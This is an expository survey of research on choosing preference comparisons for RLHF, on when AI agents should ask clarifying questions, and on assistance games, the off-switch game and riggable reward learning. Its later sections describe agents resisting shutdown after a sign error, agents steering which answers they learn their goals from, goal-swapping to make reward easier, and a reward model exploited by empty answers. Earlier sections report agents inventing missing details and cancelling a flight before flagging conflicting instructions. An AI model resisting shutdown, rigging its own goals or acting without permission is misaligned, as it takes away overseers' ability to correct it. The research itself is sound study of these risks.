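A bandit problem is a repeated choice between exploring and exploiting, named after a nickname for slot machines. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options each time and finds out only which one wins. Here the options are possible answers to a prompt.

Double Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems, uses Thompson sampling, which favours likely winners, to pick one answer and then a second to compare it with. It therefore tends to compare good answers with each other. This makes sense for a chatbot that shows both answers to a real user, who would rather not read a bad one.

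Kaixuan Ji, Jiafan He and Quanquan Gu used this framework in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2025) to prove a limit on how many comparisons their algorithm requests. The algorithm asks only when it is unsure which answer is better. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit is on the order of d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap in quality between a best answer and a worse one, so halving the gap quadruples the limit. The formula doesn't contain the number of prompts, so the algorithm eventually almost stops asking, however many prompts arrive.

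The limit describes how the number of labels needed grows, but it is useless for predicting the actual number. With 4,000 features and a gap of 0.1, it comes to 1.6 billion comparisons. In experiments, a practical version of the algorithm matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels.

### Which pairs improve the trained model?

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several of these methods by the models they produce. Their system goes through about 60,000 prompts in batches of 64, with five steps for each batch:

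1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each write an answer to every prompt.
2. An ensemble predicts each answer's score and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. A selection method picks two of the answers.
4. An AI judge, the language model Qwen 3 235B, gives each of the two a score from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average wins.
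5. The ensemble trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The researchers then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. The table shows how much each improved on its benchmarks, which are scored from 0 to 1. The language model started at 0.506 and the reward model at 0.290.

| How the system picked pairs | Average gap in judged quality | Gain of language model | Gain of reward model |
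|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Bandit method using worst-case estimates | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Large gap, by sampling | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large gap, by optimistic estimates | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Fixed pairing | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

All three standard bandit methods improved the language model less than choosing pairs at random did. Double Thompson sampling found good answers, as it was designed to, but the winning answers in its pairs averaged 4.86 out of 5 and the losing answers 4.58, so the language model had little to learn from the difference.

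The two methods that did much better are Melikidze and colleagues' own, and both look for pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. One reverses the second half of double Thompson sampling, so that the likely best answer is compared with the likely worst. The other picks the pair in which one answer would beat the other most decisively if the uncertain scores turned out favourably. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from these methods than with 60,000 random pairs.

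The fixed pairing always matches an answer from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version and treats the larger model's answer as the better one, so it needs no selection or judge. This produced the best language model and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor performance to a lack of variety in the data. The reward model may have learned to recognise little more than the small model's writing. The fixed pairing also lost much of its advantage when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training methods, while the large-gap methods still ranked near the top.

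The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark accounts for much of the difference between the language models. Without it, the large-gap methods still have higher average gains than random pairs (0.083 and 0.067, compared with 0.036), but by a smaller margin. The average gain for the fixed pairing is 0.077.

The judge in the experiment was an AI model, Qwen. People would probably be less consistent when two answers are close in quality, which might increase the advantage of large gaps, but the experiment cannot show this. The method also needed a lot of computation to save labels, since writing 30 answers to every prompt took about 600 hours of GPU time.

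### When random pairs do just as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little or no benefit from choosing pairs. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the model in training writes the candidate answers and keeps updating as labels arrive. Their active method first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then takes from those the pairs that differ most in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

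These are the results of training three of the models to be harmless, with labels from either Skywork (a strong reward model) or GPT-5-mini (a small OpenAI model). The percentages show how often the judge preferred a model's answers after this training to its answers before it.

| Model | Skywork, random | Skywork, active | GPT-5-mini, random | GPT-5-mini, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 73% | 86% | 79% |
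| Qwen 3 1.7B | 61% | 62% | 85% | 66% |
| Gemma 2B | 74% | 73% | 69% | 65% |

With GPT-5-mini, active selection preserved slightly more general ability, by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on standard benchmarks, but each round of selection and training took 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time might be worthwhile if selection saved a doctor's time by reducing the number of labels needed, but here it generally didn't.

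Active selection helped most where training was liable to go badly wrong. When Gemma 2B learned from Beaver, a reward model built for safety, random pairs lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with enormous variation among three runs. Active selection did not lower it. In one such collapse, the model's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing over 500 training steps while its win rate rose above 70%, so Beaver evidently scored empty answers highly. With Skywork or GPT-5-mini as the judge, Gemma 2B did not collapse under either method, so a better judge would also have solved the problem.

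Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and it also favoured pairs with large gaps, so that preference cannot explain why their results differ from those of Melikidze and colleagues. A more likely reason is that the two teams had different answers to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues could pair an answer from one of the largest open models with one from a model a thousand times smaller. Oh and colleagues could choose only among answers that the same model had just written, which were probably much alike. Choosing the pair with the largest gap gains little when all the gaps are small, especially if the model in training has to estimate them itself.

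More generally, active learning can disappoint because the comparisons that teach a reward model most may not be the ones that improve the language model most. In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a reward model about as good as choosing random pairs did, but the language model improved only a third as much as it did with random pairs. Many of the uncertain pairs came from small, erratic models, and even the winning answers averaged 3.67 out of 5. A reward model can still use such comparisons because it has to rank mediocre answers too, but a language model trained directly on the pairs learns to imitate the mediocre winners.

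### Asking about one pair and training on another

A system with a reward model can avoid this conflict because it can ask about one pair of answers and train on another. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Google DeepMind around a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the winner of every possible pair, and the system asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most. For example, when a prompt asked for the sentiment of a text, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

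The person's judgement updates the reward model, which then scores all 16 answers. The language model trains on the pair the person compared and on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. It can therefore learn from a large gap in quality even if the two answers the person compared were similar in quality.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched a conventional one that used 200,000. Choosing which pairs to ask about explains only part of this reduction. The conventional system collected all its labels on answers from the original model and trained the reward model once. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated both models continuously but asked about random pairs, and it also did much better than the conventional system. Continuous updating had tended to ruin models after a while, and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to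 every training signal. They also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they got this figure by extending a curve well beyond their 200,000 training prompts.

All these labels were simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the model in training, scored the two answers, and the system then picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Using a larger model makes the judgements realistically complex. But the learner's reward model assumes the same formula, which is correct for these simulated choices and might not be for people, who get tired, apply different standards, and can be swayed by an answer that merely sounds good. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers in their control tasks, none of their methods for choosing questions beat asking at random.

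## When should an agent stop and ask the person it works for?

An agent that lacks a fact can act on its best guess, search its records, or ask the person it works for. A question about what that person wants or knows is called a clarification question. The agent can use value of information to decide whether to ask or guess, but the option of searching records makes the choice harder. A search avoids interrupting the person, but it takes time and may find nothing.

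### Search again or ask?

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice between searching and asking. In their main example, an agent has to pick a supplier for a manager who hasn't said how long delivery may take. An earlier order may state the limit. Let p be the probability that the records contain it, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

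q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

Suppose p is 0.6 and α is 0.5. The first search has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance of success. If it fails, either nobody wrote the limit down (a 40% chance at the start) or the agent missed it (30%). The chance that the records contain it is now 0.30 / 0.70 = 43%, so the next search has a 21% chance of success. That falls to 14% after a second failure and 8% after a third.

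When an agent should stop searching depends on how much is lost by searching, waiting and taking up the manager's time. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay and 1 for the manager's time answering a question. The manager is free in half of all periods, so an answer takes two periods on average. If the agent has already sent a question, finding the limit on its own would save 1 for the manager's time and 2 for the delay, or 3 in total. Another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 0.1 / 3, or 3.3%. The chance stays above that until five searches have failed.

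Sending the question also interrupts the manager. If the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If the penalty is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if the penalty is 8, after three.

### Why other work can be a reason to ask early

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer but not while it searches. The purchasing agent, for example, could work out each supplier's full price, including shipping, before the manager replies.

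The table gives the expected total cost when the limit has a 50% chance of being in the records and a single search will find it if it is there. Sending a question costs 1, and the other costs are the same as before.

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the manager is busy |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

When the agent has no other work, searching first is better because it avoids interrupting the manager half the time. When it has other work, it still has to do that work even if the search succeeds. Asking at once saves very little time here, but it raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks more often can therefore make better use of the manager's time overall than one that asks less.

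This result holds only if the agent can withdraw its question when it finds the answer first. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, it would do better to search before asking.

### Several agents, one person

People increasingly run several agents at once, and the agents' questions compete for one person's attention. Wang and colleagues describe, for example, a manager who can answer one question per period. Agent A has the most urgent task, but it has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Agent B's task is less urgent, and it has only a 10% chance of finding its answer there. Agent C's task is the least urgent, but only the manager can answer its question.

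| Agents with questions | Total cost if the manager answers A first | Total cost if the manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B, the manager should answer A, because A's task is urgent. If C joins, the manager should answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. Answering A would probably leave both B and C waiting. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no priority score that each agent calculates from its own situation can give the right order in both cases.

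Wang and colleagues' solution is a central program that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and adds up the estimates. In tests on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it reduced costs by an average of 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order. On average, its costs were within 0.07% of the lowest possible.

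Very little of that reduction came from coordination. The central program saved only 1.1% more than agents that each made the same kind of calculation but ignored the others. Coordination matters more in larger groups, and with 48 tasks it saved 12%.

The researchers also had an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted person answering its questions. Coordination saved 11% when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but the saving varied greatly across the ten trials. In the other conditions, coordination saved at most 2.5%.

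The model assumes that the agents know all the probabilities, that every answer is correct, and, least realistically, that no agent acts on a guess.

### Agents that guess

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair gives the agent everything it needs. The other is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, so the agent should ask or refuse. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

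The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Scores ranged from 34% to 69% on the pairs with a missing detail and from 19% to 53% on those with an ambiguous instruction. On average, the models were right 81% of the time when they should have acted but only 59% of the time when they should have held back.

Some agents noticed the problem too late. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, and by then asking could no longer save the reservation.

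Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more often than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Developers have since replaced the newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the scores may be out of date. But the opposite trends suggest that holding back depends on how developers train a model and will not come from greater ability alone.

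Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same tendency. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents made up missing details instead of asking for them. On AbstentionBench, a set of 35,000 unanswerable questions, neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem.

Software around the model can prevent some guesses. *System 1 agents* (2026) describes a test with 174 requests that each lacked a value the tool needed. The most accurate ordinary LLM agent invented the value in 27.6% of cases, and the worst did so in 62.1%. The paper's own agents, which fill in only what the request states and ask the user for the rest, handled 86% to 94% of the requests correctly.

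The software around the model also affects how often an agent asks. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the rate at which agents asked for clarification varied more across software (standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than across models (3.9). The paper estimates that getting the information they asked for would raise agents' success on tasks with unclear goals by about 15 points.

A program can easily detect an empty field in a form, but outdated records and unwritten rules are much harder to detect because nothing looks missing.

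### Do agents ask about the right things?

Tang, Fan and colleagues tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent gets a short request and some records. An operator, played by a person or a model, has several facts that are missing from the records or wrong in them. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records say vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today the deadline is 10:00.

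The researchers used optimisation software, or a solver, to calculate how much each hidden fact matters. The solver gives every plan a loss. The best plan has a loss of 0 and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For other plans, the loss is the fraction by which they fall short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The price of not knowing a fact is its regret:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

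Suppose the shortest delivery route is 100 km but uses a road that may be closed, and the best route that avoids the road is 120 km. If the agent takes the short route and the road is closed, its loss is 1. If it takes the long route and the road is open, it drives 20% further than necessary, so its loss is 0.2. The long route is therefore the safest, and the regret is 0.2. Unlike value of information, you can calculate regret without probabilities, because it depends only on the worst case.

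An important fact can have zero regret if learning it wouldn't change the agent's decision. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so an agent has no reason to ask about that price. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In the task with two vehicles, an unwritten rule says that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. The rule's regret is zero if the agent knows only the records, but 0.141 if it knows all the other hidden facts. An agent that valued each question separately, using only the records, would never ask about this rule.

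The researchers added look-alikes to test whether agents can tell which facts matter. A look-alike has the same form as a relevant fact but never changes the best plan. For example, vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without that limit. An agent that asks about everything will uncover relevant facts and look-alikes at the same rate.

The operator answers only specific questions, because otherwise an agent could ask "Any other constraints?" and get every fact at once. A real dispatcher would probably answer that question, at least in part, so agents might learn more in practice than they do here.

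The test paired four models with a simulated operator. The models were told that their first plan would be scored, and they could revise it twice if the operator rejected it. In a separate run, they got all the facts at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Average loss, first plan | Average loss, last plan | Average loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
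| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

When the models had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans could not be carried out. So most failures came from missing information, although DeepSeek and GLM also had trouble planning larger tasks.

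GLM hardly asked anything. The other three models uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes, so they were only slightly better at finding relevant facts than look-alikes. This advantage disappeared on a group of 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

It isn't clear how much better a person would do, because no person took the planner's role. Each model also attempted each task only once, so the small differences between the two kinds of fact are uncertain.

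The models' last plans were much better than their first, but this is weak evidence of how well they asked, because an agent can also learn from a rejection that something is wrong, and often what. GLM's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it asked less than one question per task. At work, the rejection may come too late, from a driver who has already missed a deadline.

### Simulated and real users

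Testing agents with real people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually have another LLM play the user. Tang and colleagues checked how realistic this is by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks.

After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. People often said only that the plan was wrong. An LLM given simple instructions to play the operator left the fact out 7% of the time. People also wrote shorter messages, averaging 24 characters compared with the LLM's 35.

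With the same planning agent, fewer first plans failed when people answered (33%) than when the simulated operator did (48.5%), so people weren't harder to work with throughout. After revisions, 7.6% of plans failed with people and 6.1% with the simulated operator, which made it easier to recover from a bad plan but not to avoid one.

The participants weren't real dispatchers or nurses. They had the hidden facts written in front of them and software that checked each plan. A real dispatcher would have to remember that a driver is leaving early, and might not think of it until the plan was wrong.

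Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which leaves out the correcting fact in 48% of replies, and tested the four models with it. They also compared it with the simpler operator on 24 tasks, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The first plan failed on 16 tasks with the realistic operator and 14 with the simpler one, but on only one or two when the operator gave all the facts at the start. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on which simulated operator they used. But a model in training adapts to the user it practises with, so it may learn bad habits from an unrealistic one.

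### Training models to ask

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback gives models little incentive to ask questions. It usually scores each reply separately, and a question doesn't complete the task, so a confident guess may score higher.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) rewarded questions for their effect on the final answer. One model played a user with an invented personality, such as the owner of a small restaurant in Brooklyn. GPT-4, which could see the personality, wrote an ideal answer to the user's request. The model in training couldn't see it, so it had to ask questions. For each combination of user and request, the researchers generated ten conversations and kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, then trained the model on the conversations they had kept.

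After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of requests. When other models played the user, the figure was at most 65% or 62%, depending on the model, so some of what the trained model had learned was specific to the model that played the user during training.

The researchers also had to train the model on its own answers, because when they trained it only on questions, it stopped answering and kept asking. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers failed too. Those answers used facts about the user that hadn't come up in the conversation, so the model learned to make up such facts.

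In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead scored each reply by the conversation that followed. They simulated the next few turns several times, with GPT-4o mini as the user, and scored the results for success, brevity and how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The model trained on these scores first asked how the user wanted the text split. That question would earn nothing if only the immediate reply were scored, because it contains no code.

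On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% before training and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10% before training and 4% for GPT-4o. So the training partly taught it to ask more often even when the question is clear.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and took 10.4% less time. The third assistant, the original model with an instruction to ask questions, was slower than the other two, and one person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." So telling a model to ask is a poor substitute for training it, at least with a small model like this one.

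Later methods also penalise bad questions. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a model loses 2 points for answering too early or for still asking when it should give its final answer. It loses 0.8 for a question that doesn't address any missing detail, gains 0.8 for one that addresses at least one, and gains 1 for one that covers them all. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a reward similar to that of Deng and colleagues. If a frozen copy of the model puts the probability of the correct answer at 20% without the user's reply and 80% with it, the reward for the question is the logarithm of 4.

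These methods seem to improve how well agents judge when to ask, as well as how often they ask. A model trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. When models using other methods asked about as often, they made noticeably worse decisions.

Better simulated users may help further. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that a simulated user trained only to convey its task can learn to describe the whole task in its first message, which leaves an agent nothing to ask. The paper's training method therefore also rewards natural behaviour. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users on real people's conversations with AI assistants, then uses them to train agents.

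### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions of real work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but interruptions increased less than questions did.

Anthropic used Claude to classify why the agent stopped and why people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons:

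| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
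| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

Anthropic takes the increase in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Another possible reason is that complex tasks involve more decisions, so even an agent that stopped at random would ask more questions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts, may affect the numbers.

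The data also can't show cases where Claude Code guessed and nobody noticed. Some of the people who interrupted to supply missing context may have been giving Claude Code information it should have asked for.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude made the rest. The study doesn't show which of Claude's decisions people would have wanted to make themselves, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

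One way to check for unnecessary questions would be to have an agent record, each time it asks, what it would do without an answer. If the answers rarely changed its plans, it would be asking too many questions. Finding the questions it should have asked but didn't is harder, because someone would have to compare the finished work with what the person wanted.

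## Can an agent influence the answers it learns from?

An agent that asks a question usually treats the answer as evidence about what a person wants, but its choices of whom to ask, how to word the question and what to say first can each change the answer. If the agent's reward depends on the answers, it may get more reward from convenient answers than from true ones. One way to give it an incentive to seek true answers is to make it uncertain about its own goal.

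### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot working together, in what researchers now call an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only probabilities for its possible values. If the robot sees the person make coffee every morning, it should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself.

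The robot and the person both gain if the robot learns θ, so the robot has a reason to ask and the person to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then probably make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better by making one of each, which loses 0.04 but shows the robot that the two items are about equally valuable.

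Finding the best strategies is hard when there are many possible goals. Earlier work mostly used around ten goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) used an environment with about 10^400. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms whose total reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong.

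### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person approve it or switch the robot off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An assistant can book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and then the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so the assistant gains 8 by letting Alice stop it, which is the value of the information in her answer.

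The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident, and also if Alice sometimes answers wrongly, for example because she misreads the proposal. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, which is less than 10 once e exceeds about 31%.

| What the assistant thinks the booking is worth | Book without asking | Ask, if Alice is always right | Error rate above which it won't ask |
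|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

In the last row, the assistant is sure that Alice would like the hotel, so it will ignore her if there is any chance she answers wrongly. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

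In the off-switch paper's simulations, an agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the agent more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### What if the agent's model of the person is wrong?

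*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single programming error makes an agent disobey an order to stop. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the agent calculates the value as either 2 or 54. An order to stop can still teach the agent about θ, but it will take the risky action anyway, because both values are greater than 1.

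This disaster happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected result, which outweighs anything the person could gain in the other cases. If the programmer instead makes the agent obey a shutdown order automatically, the person can ask for the safe action and switch off any agent that does something else. The expected result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. However, a faulty agent may find a way to avoid situations where the switch works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately, in an agent that has no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not design one.

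Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects more broadly that an agent unsure what people want would do better to stay on, learn all it can about their wishes, and then act on its conclusion than to let them switch it off. If its way of inferring those wishes is flawed, it will reach the wrong conclusion and have no further reason to defer. It may also foresee this and resist being switched off now.

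Russell replied to Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that an agent could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero at the start. He added that staying on to learn more is also an action, and that an agent unsure whether people would allow it should ask. Yudkowsky answered that the agent will stop deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He believes that any rule people now know how to write for inferring human wishes would by then have led the agent far from those wishes.

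"The Off-Switch Game" and Carey's paper differ mainly on whether the agent's model could be wrong in a way that evidence cannot correct. Carey's example of a sign error is a simple case of this, so people need an off switch that works whether or not the agent agrees. "The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

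An agent may also skip asking because it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has a program that will delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the program is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

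| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1 and approve on version 2, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the agent runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the result is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an agent that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational person may act without permission. If the agent could tell the person which program it has, the person could make every decision correctly, which is worth 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing a limited amount of communication, sometimes makes the agent defer less.

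Neth adds that an agent may not want to learn at all if it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly, or if it gives special weight to the worst case, since an answer might mislead it. Neth also points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these games. The games show what incentives an agent would have if it followed those rules, not what a chatbot will do.

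### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In an assistance game, the goal, θ, is fixed from the start, so the agent can discover it but not change it. Many learning systems instead treat whatever people say as the goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) showed what can go wrong when an agent learns its goal this way while pursuing it.

The paper's example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. A similar problem could arise for an agent that prepares a company's accounts. It has to find out whether to write a summary or carry out a full audit, and it can ask one of two managers, Ann or Bob. Whatever that manager says becomes its goal. The agent gets a reward of 10 if its goal is the summary, which is easy, but only 1 if its goal is the audit, which is hard.

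| What the agent knows | Chance of "summary" if it asks Ann | Chance if it asks Bob | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers agree, but it doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each manager is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Influenceable but unriggable |
| Ann will say "summary" and Bob will say "audit" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's observations just tell it what those facts are. Learning is riggable if the agent can change which goal it should expect to learn. With two possible goals, it is unriggable if

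Σ P(h | π) × P(goal | h)

is the same for every strategy π the agent might follow, where h is a complete record of the agent's actions and observations. In the second row, the choice of manager decides the goal whenever the two disagree, but the agent can't tell in advance which choice will lead to the easier one.

In the third row, the agent will ask Ann even if asking her subtracts 1 from its payoff and asking Bob subtracts nothing, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. It learns nothing by asking, since it already knows what each manager will say.

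A riggable agent may also choose not to ask. If it knows that both managers want the audit, it can predict that asking either one would give it the hard goal. Until it asks, it treats each goal as 50% likely, so it can write the summary and give itself an expected score of 0.5 × 10 = 5. In Armstrong and colleagues' simulation of the child's choice, the agent went straight for the banker's money without asking. It gave itself an expected score of 4.9, although its score for the correct goal was −0.1.

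Unriggable learning can still go wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap its goal, so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it is equally likely to want white or black to win, but it will choose the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

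The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. For example, the accounting agent's goal could be whatever Ann would have said if nobody had switched the agent on. Persuading her to say "summary" would then not change the goal. In a version of the simulation where the parents' answers were independent and the mother's was correct, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It earned an average of 2.45 by the correct standard, while an agent with the remedy earned 5.0.

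One drawback is that designers must choose the default policy in advance and define precisely what counts as asking Ann. The agent must also work out what would have happened in a situation that never occurred. The most serious drawback is that people can't easily correct the process later. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

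### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, but training on them rewards whatever gets a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users.

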